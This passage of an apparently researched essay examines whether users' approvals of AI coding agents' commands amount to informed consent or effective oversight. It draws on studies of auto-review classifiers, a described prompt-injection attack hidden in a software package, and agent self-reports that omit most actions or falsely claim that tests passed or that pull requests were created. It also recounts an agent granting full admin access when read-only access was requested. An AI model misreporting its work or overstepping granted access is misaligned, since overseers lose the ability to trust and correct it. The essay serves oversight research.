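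But even if 46% of the 910 testers who approved the command would have refused it on their own computer, people would have caught only about 53% of the dangerous commands, far fewer than the 89% the automatic check blocked. The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

A second objection is that Anthropic sells Claude Code and was arguing for its own alternative to manual approval. Outside organisations did some of the work. The research company recorded the testers' decisions, and Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the automatic check with synthetic examples of harmful behaviour. Anthropic strengthened the check in response, and the share of Apollo's examples it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Still, Anthropic arranged these tests and published the results itself.

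The comparison also lacks the legitimate approval rate, because Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the automatic check blocked in this experiment. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, found that about 10% of its sessions included at least one block, but that figure doesn't show how many blocks were mistaken.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, accepted the main conclusion in a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). He agreed that "Confirmation fatigue is real" and that automatic review is better than constant approvals, but pointed out that the check still misses 11% of dangerous commands.

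Willison was more doubtful about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in a web page, file or other material it reads. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models with automatic review, but he wanted more independent confirmation. He imagined a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a program before the tests, supposedly to download model files but actually to steal data. A person would probably miss this attack too, since "Download model files for the tests" would seem a reasonable explanation.

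Real sessions offer some further support for automatic review. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. But users chose their own settings, and those who prefer manual approval may do riskier work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged, so they don't show how common such harm is overall.

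### Automatic review by default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Large organisations could still choose, and Anthropic planned to notify their administrators before changing the default.

A classifier model now checks each tool call and either allows or blocks it. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

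The classifier also receives information that a one-line explanation usually leaves out. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, such as `git reset --hard`, the classifier gets Git's list of current changes in the project. When the agent wants to publish code, the software checks whether the destination is public or private. Some of the classifier's advantage over people may come from better information as well as steady attention. A prompt for a human reviewer could include the same facts.

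Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers or staff depend on. This fits the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Of 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at important milestones and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

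The advice will work only if people pay more attention when prompts are rare. People's obedience to malware warnings shows that they can take a security message seriously, but those warnings were almost always right. Most of an agent's production changes will be harmless, so people could learn to expect false alarms even from rare prompts. Anthropic tested people who saw many prompts, so its results don't show how well people would review only a few important ones.

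## What agents' own summaries leave out

If an agent's one-line explanation leaves out something important, the user won't discover it by reading the line more carefully. The best evidence on how faithfully agents describe their actions comes from the reports they write after finishing a task, because researchers can compare those reports with what the software recorded.

### Four claims about 59 actions

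The software around an agent keeps an action log, a record of everything the agent executed. When the agent finishes, it writes a self-report, its own account of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the two in a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. About 83% of the sessions came from Claude Code.

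Their main measure is omission, the share of logged actions that the report doesn't refer to:

omission = 1 − (actions that at least one claim refers to ÷ all logged actions)

Each claim in a report was matched to at most one action. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Even if each claim refers to a different action, a four-claim report on a 59-action session covers only 6.8% of the actions, so its omission is 0.932.

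Across the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, reports left out an average of 90.6% of the agent's actions, mentioning about one in eleven. The typical report mentioned a slightly smaller share, because reports on some short sessions covered more of the work and raised the average.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a language model list the kinds of action implied by each report alone, such as reading a file, editing one or running a command. They scored the list against the log, counting both wrong and missing entries. The mean score was 0.202 out of 1. This kind of score can be higher than the share of actions recovered, though they describe the result as recovering about a fifth of the agent's actions. For example, a reader who correctly listed four of 59 actions and nothing else would score 0.127 after recovering less than 7% of the log.

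### How much of the omission matters

Most of this omission is inevitable, because a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. Few users want a sentence about each of the 30 files an agent opened while looking for a bug. The matching rule also undercounts what reports cover. For example, it gives "Updated the date format in 12 files" credit for one edit, although the sentence describes 12.

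The omission rate also counts every action equally. In a session of 59 actions, a report that mentions only a permanent deletion has an omission rate of 0.983. A report that mentions four harmless file reads but not the deletion has a lower, and so better, rate of 0.932. In the whole collection, 1,148 actions (0.3%) looked like irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. The omission rate for those commands alone would be more relevant to approval prompts, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't report it.

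Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured what a reader could learn from agents' reports instead of counting the actions they mentioned. Agents worked on 37 real programming problems, and the researchers generated 4,799 questions about what had happened, including what had failed and which risks remained. A model scored 92.7% when it read the full record, but 52.0% when it read only the agents' reports and the user's instructions. Some questions were about minor details, but the gap was still 36 points on a sample of questions that two other models both judged relevant to supervising the agent.

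The agents themselves scored 93.6% when asked directly, so users could have obtained most of the missing information by asking, but only if they knew there was something to ask about.

Length explains only part of this gap. When the researchers used the full record to rewrite reports without making them longer, scores rose by about eight points. Adding evidence about events helped, but mentioning more events made no detectable difference. Human annotators estimated that more than half of the missing information concerned matters the report had mentioned without enough detail to answer the question. These results come from models reading reports, and people may do better or worse.

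### Reports that resemble the plan

A report can also describe what the agent intended to do instead of what it did. Suppose an agent plans to edit the code and run the tests, but only edits the code. If it then reports that it "edited the code and ran the tests", the report matches the plan, but the log contains no test run.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured this by taking the share of a report's actions that fit the plan, in order, and subtracting the share that fit the log. The example scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Across 2,327 sessions the median was exactly zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the score rose as the agent's actions departed further from the plan (correlation 0.55). Reports tended to match the log when agents followed their plans, but tended to resemble the plan when agents had largely abandoned it.

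The lengths of the plans, logs and reports didn't explain this pattern. But the measure is coarse, because it sorts all actions into six types and most reports contain only a few claims. It also can't show why reports drift or whether the finished work was worse.

Some developers take a shortcut and judge an agent's finished work by comparing its report with the plan. If the agent skipped a step but its report follows the plan anyway, this comparison won't reveal the omission.

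### Claims without a matching action

In some reports, the agent claimed things that its log did not support. In one, it wrote "All tests pass", but it had only searched through the test files and never run them. In another, it wrote "Created PR #117" (a pull request, or proposal to add changes to a project). It had inspected some automatic checks and read some files, but had run no command that creates a pull request. A developer could understand either sentence and still be misled about what the agent had done.

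Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to find out how common such claims were. Where simple text matching couldn't settle a claim, a language model judged whether the log supported it. By this method, 35.3% of claims were unsupported. They then checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand:

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Person: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Person: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

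The model and the person agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, and chance would have produced about 45 agreements. Most of the model's errors favoured the agent, as the model accepted 37 claims that the person rejected. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from the 35.3% figure, but they suggest that the true figure is probably higher.

The same model helped match claims to actions for the omission measure. Its leniency would make reports look more complete than they were, but counting only one action per claim makes them look less complete, so the true omission could be somewhat above or below 0.906.

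Human annotation provides a firmer estimate. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from the same collection against the records of the work. One researcher annotated the reports and another verified the annotations. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37%. This figure is not directly comparable to the 35.3%, which is a share of claims rather than reports. The 37% also includes reports with claims that may have been true but that the agent had no good evidence for.

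Developers often notice such claims only when something fails. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, including most of the same collection, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. Of these, 22.6% involved inaccurate reporting. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while objections of all kinds became less frequent. It may have grown because other problems declined faster, not because agents misreported more often. The count leaves out any false claims that developers believed.

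### Four kinds of misleading simplification

The summary "Created PR #117" is false, and checking for the pull request would show that. Simplifications are harder to catch because they are usually partly true. Four kinds of simplification are especially relevant to one-line explanations.

A summary can leave out a consequence. In one task that Xu and colleagues studied, an agent was repairing Django, a framework for building websites. The agent found that on some sites, a person who changed their password and then returned on another device might get a server error instead of being logged out. Its reports didn't convey this risk. A reader could understand everything in them and still release the change without knowing what to test.

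Some summaries give the purpose of an action instead of its effect. In a case from Yang and colleagues, a developer reported that a program's database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and wrote, "This ensures tables exist". That was the code's purpose, but the developer restarted the program and got the same errors because the new code called a routine that discarded every instruction it received. "Clean up leftover build files" would be misleading in the same way if the command also deleted a morning's work.

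An agent can also report an outcome that it hasn't checked. One agent ran a tool that looks for mistakes in code, but kept only the lines of output showing how many files the tool had checked. It then reported "All clean", but a later run found a formatting error. Another agent sent out a fix for a website and reported that the site was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had been run on the previous version. These cases are harder to spot than a report of "All tests pass" when no tests were run, because a developer who looks for evidence of a check will find some.

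Finally, a general word such as "all" can hide how much an action changed. A developer asked for a dropdown menu in place of text boxes on a web page. The agent changed one form and reported "All changes are in place", but other controls on the page still had text boxes. Before a deletion, words such as "leftover" or "temporary" can understate the damage, much as "doubled" hid the size of the risk in the warning about contraceptive pills.

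A one-line summary can have several of these faults at once, and they need different fixes. For example, a list of affected files shows the extent of a deletion but not whether anyone ran the tests.

### Broader claims in summaries of research

AI summaries of scientific papers provide further evidence about general wording, and they can be compared with the original text. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped a quantity or a reference to particular people, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

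One paper reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. A model described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, leaving out the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The numbers for the summaries were:

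| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in three of these four models. An instruction such as "describe the command accurately" may therefore do little to make a one-line explanation more accurate, and agent developers should test it before relying on it.

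For full-length medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by the tested models as in summaries by medical experts. None of the Claude models' summaries differed significantly from the original abstracts in this respect, so summarising doesn't inevitably make conclusions broader.

The measure counts even a change from "was associated with" to "is associated with" as a broader claim, although many readers would hardly notice the difference. A later study suggests that readers interpret general wording differently. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people conclusions such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Laypeople rated such statements as more credible and more broadly applicable than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave even higher ratings.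 If this carries over to commands, a beginner may think a phrase is a complete description when an expert would read it as a rough one.

All ten models in the 2025 study are now old, and newer ones may do better. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* compared 300-word summaries by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 with summaries by human experts and found no significant differences. But it used only one set of medical recommendations, on rehabilitation after knee injuries, so it is limited evidence that newer models no longer have the problem.

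Caveats can also disappear before a model starts summarising. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields, a model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. The study tested only one model and a few journals. An agent that resumes a task from an earlier self-report may similarly miss doubts and limits that appear only in the full record.

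### Consent forms that AI simplifies or writes

Consent forms are a closer comparison, because patients use them to decide whether to accept treatment. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language*, researchers used ChatGPT-4o to simplify consent forms for liver surgery from seven South Korean institutions. The new versions were clearly easier to read. But specialists rated their descriptions of risk lower than those in the originals, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review of such studies. In that review, none of the studies on AI-edited consent forms had shown that patients understood them better.

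A newer model left out less but added things that weren't true of the patient, or that nobody had established. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, had DeepSeek-V4-pro write consent texts for 70 patients who had already been treated with drugs for rheumatic diseases at a Beijing hospital. The model was writing new texts from medical records, not simplifying existing ones. The researchers compared its texts with those that physicians had written for the same patients:

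| | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Median quality score | 60 | 50 |
| Average reading level (1–8, higher is harder) | 7.87 | 7.10 |
| Texts with an omission | 8.6% | 20.0% |
| Texts with an inaccuracy | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| Texts with an unsupported statement about the patient | 27.1% | 0% |

The differences in omissions and inaccuracies could be due to chance, but the difference in unsupported statements is too large for that. In a typical unsupported statement, the model presented a medically plausible guess as a fact about the patient.

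Three rheumatologists scored the quality of the texts without knowing who had written each one. They had the patient's records and rated, among other things, how faithful each text was to its sources. Their faithfulness ratings did not differ significantly between the AI's texts and the physicians'. Other physicians found the unsupported statements by checking each statement against the records. If specialists with the records at hand can give such texts good marks, a developer is unlikely to notice a plausible mistake in an agent's explanation just by reading it.

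No patients read these texts, so the study can't show what they would have believed. The ASCO Post's *AI Simplifies Patients' Comprehension of CT Reports* (2025) covers a study in which patients understood their cancer scan results better after a model simplified the reports. The model also introduced medically important errors, and a patient who understands a simplified report well will take those in too.

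### From reports to prompts

Self-reports come after an action, when the user can no longer refuse it, so the results apply only partly to approval prompts. The high omission rate doesn't apply to prompts, because a prompt usually describes one command rather than 59. But a single command can have hundreds of effects, and a ten-word explanation may cover only one of them.

An explanation written before an action can leave out a consequence, name a purpose or use a vague word just as easily as a report written afterward. It can't misreport an outcome that hasn't happened yet, but it can imply that the action will succeed. "Fix the login error" sounds like a description of an edit, but nobody will know whether the edit fixes the error until someone tests it.

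Plans are less reliable than explanations of single commands, because the agent can depart from a plan after stating it. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the steps in their stated plans. A user who approves a plan, or tells the software to stop asking about certain commands, may therefore be approving actions the agent never described. More generally, the text a user sees can differ from the action the software executes.

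A false report can also lead a user to approve a later action they should have refused. Suppose an agent reports "All tests pass" without having run them, then asks to publish the code. The explanation for this request, "Publish the changes to the main branch", may be accurate and complete. The user may understand it fully and still make a bad decision because they believe the earlier report. The software could prevent this by adding a fact from its own log, such as "No tests run since the last edit".

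Software could also check the agent's wording before the user sees it. Yang and colleagues built a detector around GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the earlier records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims annotators identified, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers just asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found only 60%. The judge that failed in the earlier study was Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, so its failure doesn't mean that every automatic check will fail. But a detector that reads only past records can't determine what a command is about to do. Before a deletion, it would also need a list of the files at risk.

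None of these studies compared one-line explanations with the commands they described. To do this, researchers could run a large sample of commands in copies of real projects, record everything that changed, and ask people to predict the changes from the explanation alone. This would show how often people understand an explanation correctly but still predict the wrong changes.

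## Whether such an approval counts as consent or as oversight

An approval prompt lets the user permit an agent to act on their files, money or messages, and it gives someone a chance to catch a harmful action before it runs. Either can happen without the other. A developer who knows exactly what `git clean -fdx` will delete, and no longer wants any of it, gives full permission for a very destructive command. An automatic check can also catch the danger and block the command without anyone having consented.

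### Permission that requires understanding

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) distinguishes autonomous authorisation from institutional consent. People autonomously authorise something when they intentionally permit it, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. Institutional consent is whatever satisfies the rules of a hospital or court, such as a signature on the right form. A hospital can therefore have a valid signature from a patient who never autonomously authorised the operation.

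A click on "Yes" always works as institutional consent, because the software treats it as permission. Whether it is also an autonomous authorisation depends on what the user understood. Faden and Beauchamp require a person to understand the descriptions of the action that matter to the decision, but not to understand the action completely. For `git clean -fdx`, the user would need to know roughly which files will disappear and that Git can't restore them. A user who expects to lose only compiled output has authorised a different action from the one that runs.

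By this standard, a user who skipped the one-line explanation, misread it or believed a misleading one lacks the understanding that consent requires. The standard would also disqualify a lot of medical consent, since only about half of the trial participants in the pooled surveys understood randomisation. Faden and Beauchamp can reply that institutions may reasonably accept less when little is at stake, such as when a user approves `ls` without reading the prompt.

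### Permission as a waiver

Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), treat consent as a way for people to waive particular claims against others, such as the claim that nobody may cut them open or read their letters. Their other claims stay in place, so a patient who agrees to the removal of their appendix hasn't agreed to the removal of a kidney.

On this view, consent needs adequate communication, which means honest, accurate and relevant information in terms the listener can follow. It doesn't need full disclosure, which Manson and O'Neill consider unattainable, so short prompts can meet the standard more easily. "Permanently deletes 212 files, including 3 you wrote today" could be adequate. "Clean up leftover build files" is not, however well the user understands it, because it omits what they are giving up.

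Manson and O'Neill also point out that people consent to an action under a description, and that agreeing to one description doesn't mean agreeing to every other true description of the same action. In an example from Anthropic, a staff member asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The automatic check caught the mismatch. A person who approved "Set up billing access" would not have agreed to give full control of the account, although the same command would have done both.

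People can waive only their own claims. If the folder contains the only copy of a colleague's data, the user's "Yes" doesn't give the colleague's permission, even if the user understood the command perfectly.

The two theories differ most over a user who ignores a clear and accurate explanation. Faden and Beauchamp would say that this user has not autonomously authorised the action. Manson and O'Neill put more weight on the speaker's duties, so on their account the agent's maker has arguably done its part. Their account suits software better, because a company controls what it displays but can't see what users understand. But a maker that shows 60 prompts in a session can hardly expect users to read them all, so the clarity of each explanation is a weak defence.

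### What a reasonable person would want to know

Courts have had to decide which facts doctors must tell patients. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon had not told a 19-year-old with back pain that an operation on his spine carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. A US federal appeals court held that a doctor must normally disclose any material risk, meaning one that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant when deciding about treatment. This duty did not depend on what doctors customarily disclosed.

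The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) and added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would consider it significant. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this, partly because serious injury to the baby was unlikely and partly because she thought that women who heard about the risk would choose a caesarean. But the test covers facts that would change many patients' decisions.

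Both judgments concern doctors, so they apply to approval prompts only by analogy. A reasonable developer would care that `git clean -fdx` is about to delete a morning's untracked work, so describing the command as "Clean up leftover build files" would omit a material fact, though not in a fresh copy of the project, where there is no such work to lose.

The part of the test about the particular patient could be demanding for agents, because they often know a lot about their users. An agent that helped write a page of code an hour ago may have evidence in the same conversation that the user values the page and hasn't saved it in Git. A doctor who knew as much about a patient would have to mention the risk.

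Materiality also limits how much to disclose. The court in *Montgomery* warned that doctors don't fulfil their duty by bombarding patients with technical information they can't grasp, or by routinely demanding a signature. Showing someone a raw command they can't read, or a list of 4,000 file names, would fail for the same reason.

Passing this test still wouldn't prove that the user understood. The court in *Canterbury* focused on what the doctor disclosed. A doctor who makes a reasonable effort to inform a patient has met the duty even if the patient, through no fault of the doctor's, doesn't fully understand the information.

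### "Specific" and "informed" in data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also defines consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. "Specific" means that people consent to particular purposes, and "informed" means that they know at least who will use their data and what for. The company must be able to show that they consented, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

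This definition remains current. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the AI Act, uses nearly the same words to describe the consent of people shown in AI-generated intimate images. Proposed changes to the GDPR itself were still under negotiation when that regulation took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The GDPR covers only personal data, so it rarely applies to deleting build files. If an agent sends customers' details to an outside service and the company relies on consent, the company needs consent from the customers, not from the employee who clicks "Yes".

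The GDPR has an important weakness as a model for approval prompts. Much of what it requires for consent to be "informed" is a statement of purpose, and "Clean up leftover build files" provides one. Stating the purpose protects people under the GDPR because the law restricts companies from reusing the data for unrelated purposes, but nothing similar restricts a shell command. `git clean -fdx` deletes untracked files, including any that hold passwords, whatever the agent intended, so a prompt has to state the effect as well.

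The word "specific" is more helpful. It counts against the option "yes, and stop asking about commands of this kind", which covers future commands in folders the user may never have seen. The user could cancel this permission later, but that wouldn't restore files already deleted. The permission would be easier to defend if it covered one folder and only reversible commands.

### What the EU requires of human oversight

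None of these standards measures how well people catch harmful actions. Article 14 of the AI Act comes closer. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this work must be able to:

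- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

A "No" button helps a person override the agent, but whether they can interpret the request depends on what the prompt displays. A permanent deletion can't be reversed, so for such commands the decision before the action matters more.

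Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action, and it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities.

Most coding agents probably fall outside these rules. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists eight sensitive areas where an AI system can count as high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. AI in certain regulated products can also count as high-risk. An agent that tidies a software project normally wouldn't fall under any of the eight areas, but one that sorts job applications probably would.

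Providers can't escape the high-risk category by adding an approval prompt. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a condition of compliance that has no effect on classification. Another law firm, Hogan Lovells, warns that general-purpose agents could count as high-risk if their documentation doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. The guidelines are only drafts, but they could extend Article 14 to many more agents.

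No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. The original deadline for the eight areas was 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation moved it to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. For AI in regulated products, the deadline is now 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before their deadline will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

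### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not define it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively. All four apply to a user at an approval prompt.

*Causal power* means that the person can change what happens. A "No" button provides it only if pressing it stops the action. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a control that makes no real difference, such as a broken stop button. A refusal would be close to a pseudo-option if the agent then deleted the same files with another command. In Michael and Roesner's tests, the user had no option at all when Claude created an email draft without asking.

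*Epistemic access* means that the person knows enough about the risk and how to avert it, even if they don't know many of the details. This is the condition that a one-line explanation can help them meet, or stop them from meeting if it misleads them.

*Self-control* includes the ability to keep paying attention. If a job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander, the job itself makes oversight ineffective. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which suggests that long sessions weaken self-control.

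*Fitting intentions* means that the person wants to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues describe a conflict for an HR manager who must both hire the best candidates and correct unfairness in an AI system's rankings. A developer has a milder version of this conflict, because they want to finish the task that the prompt interrupts. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions, acknowledges that designers may not be able to prevent bad intentions but suggests that making oversight work more satisfying could encourage good ones.

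Better wording mainly improves epistemic access, so it can't make up for a missing button, exhausted attention or a strong wish to get on with the job. Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much of each condition is enough, because that depends on context. Their list of conditions is therefore more useful for diagnosing why oversight failed than for deciding whether a particular prompt is good enough.

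### When oversight protects the system

Weak oversight can be worse than none if it persuades people to accept a system they would otherwise question. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by a computer, some required that officials be able to depart from its advice, and some required "meaningful" oversight. Green found little evidence that people could do what any of these policies required. In one trial of live facial recognition, for example, London police judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

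According to Green, such policies therefore create a false sense of security. They also let vendors advertise a system as better than people, then answer criticism by pointing to the person who checks it. An agent's maker could likewise sell the agent as a way to avoid supervising every step, yet cite the user's approval of every step as its safeguard.

Green finds a similar contradiction in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which allowed judges to consider a computer's risk score as long as it didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score can't improve decisions unless it is allowed to change some of them.

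Green's evidence mostly concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Nobody can check such a prediction on the spot, but software can list the files that a command would delete. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers with better evidence approved far fewer harmful requests. This is consistent with Green's argument, which accepts that better design may bring some improvement, but it suggests that approval prompts have more room to improve than many of the systems Green criticises.

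Green would require government agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and obtain public approval before using the algorithm. A modest version for AI agents would be to expect companies to publish approval rates for both harmful and harmless actions before they call an approval prompt a safeguard.

### Blame for the person who clicked

Approval also affects who gets the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility for an accident can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that a moral crumple zone protects the system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

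Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct gauge for the water and inferred its level from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filters and told staff to cut corners when testing valves. Yet a newspaper headline two weeks later read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

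The operators made the accident worse, but they acted on misleading information. A user who approves a deletion because of a misleading one-line explanation is in a similar position. The record will contain the user's "Yes", but probably not who decided that ten words were enough to describe a command.

Recent experiments suggest that people readily assign responsibility this way. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked 1,801 people in four experiments to imagine a mistake by a two-member lending team at a bank. The story didn't show which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, people gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they imagined themselves as the human. They apparently did so because they considered the AI less autonomous. The human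 in these imagined cases was a teammate, not someone approving the AI's actions, so the effect at a real approval prompt could be larger or smaller.

In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to a drone crash, than participants who had a meaningful choice. Users may therefore feel little responsibility for a routine approval, even if others later treat it as the decisive act.

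Sterz and colleagues would excuse many such users, because they consider causal power, epistemic access and self-control necessary for moral responsibility. Someone who had no way of knowing that a line was misleading lacked epistemic access. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) take a stricter view in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, arguing that a person who deploys an agent owes an explanation for harm within their role even if they did nothing wrong. That person may not deserve blame, since they may be able to justify or excuse what happened. If the software failed to follow reasonable instructions, the provider owes an explanation too, but this doesn't reduce what the user owes.

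It is fair to treat a "Yes" as a reason to ask what the user knew and to ask the company what it displayed, but the "Yes" doesn't settle who was at fault.

Baum and colleagues also doubt that approving individual actions works for long tasks. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. If she approved every reply, she would lose the benefit of having the agent, and if she only reviewed overall patterns, she would notice some harms too late. They propose that she set rules, values and conditions for escalation in advance, then inspect what the agent did and revise the rules. They believe this could satisfy Article 14.

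There is little evidence yet that people can carry out this philosophical proposal well. In Yan's experiment, people who had set general rules still approved most of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked them about. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that documented rules and regular inspections could also become "oversight theatre".

### What approvals still do well

Approval prompts are still useful because they let users refuse. No automatic check can fully replace that, because some decisions depend on what a person wants. A safety check can't identify, for example, which participants in Yan's experiment wanted the travel insurance.

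An approval can also specify exactly what the user agreed to. In the design by Hossain and colleagues, the software ties each approval to the details the user reviewed, and checks again if they change. The limits that users set at the start, such as "summary totals only", also help catch violations. The researchers' tracking software caught 69 of 80 violations that built up over several steps when it compared actions with these limits, but only 30 when it did not. Without the comparison, false alarms also rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases. Generic warnings about sensitive actions did not make up for the missing limits.

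Approvals leave a record, which helps people reconstruct what went wrong. A record of the click alone would mostly help to assign blame, so to be fair to the user, it should also include the exact text on the screen, the command that ran and the facts the software had at the time.

People may also be most useful in cases that software can't settle. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending reviewers the requests for which the tracking software lacks evidence and telling them what is missing. This would also reduce the number of prompts.

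### How much a "Yes" reveals

Dividing the approval rate for legitimate requests by the rate for unsafe ones measures how much an approval reveals about an action. The ratio is how many times as likely reviewers are to approve a harmless request as a harmful one, so a ratio of 1 means that an approval gives no information about whether the request is harmful.

The ratio was about 1.7 (91.7 ÷ 55.0) with the short description tested by Hossain and colleagues, and about 3.5 (85.8 ÷ 24.2) with the consequence screen.

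Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. Reviewers with the short description would approve 55 of these and about 9,075 of the harmless ones, so 0.60% of the approved requests would be harmful. With the consequence screen, they would approve about 24 harmful requests and 8,500 harmless ones, which leaves 0.28%. The same calculation gives these results for all four screens:

| Review | Approval ratio | Harmful share of approved requests, if 1% of all requests are harmful |
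|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.00% |
| Short description | 1.7 | 0.60% |
| Exact action | 2.1 | 0.48% |
| Log | 2.7 | 0.37% |
| Consequence | 3.5 | 0.28% |

An approval based on a short description therefore provides some information, but it removes less than half of the risk, while the consequence screen removes almost three quarters. Compared with the short description, the screen would stop about 31 more harmful requests in 10,000, but reviewers would also refuse nearly 580 more harmless ones. That trade is worth making if the harm is a destroyed database, but not if it is a misplaced file.

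These figures assume that people would behave the same way when 1% of requests are harmful as they did when half were, and the ratios are rough because the groups were small.

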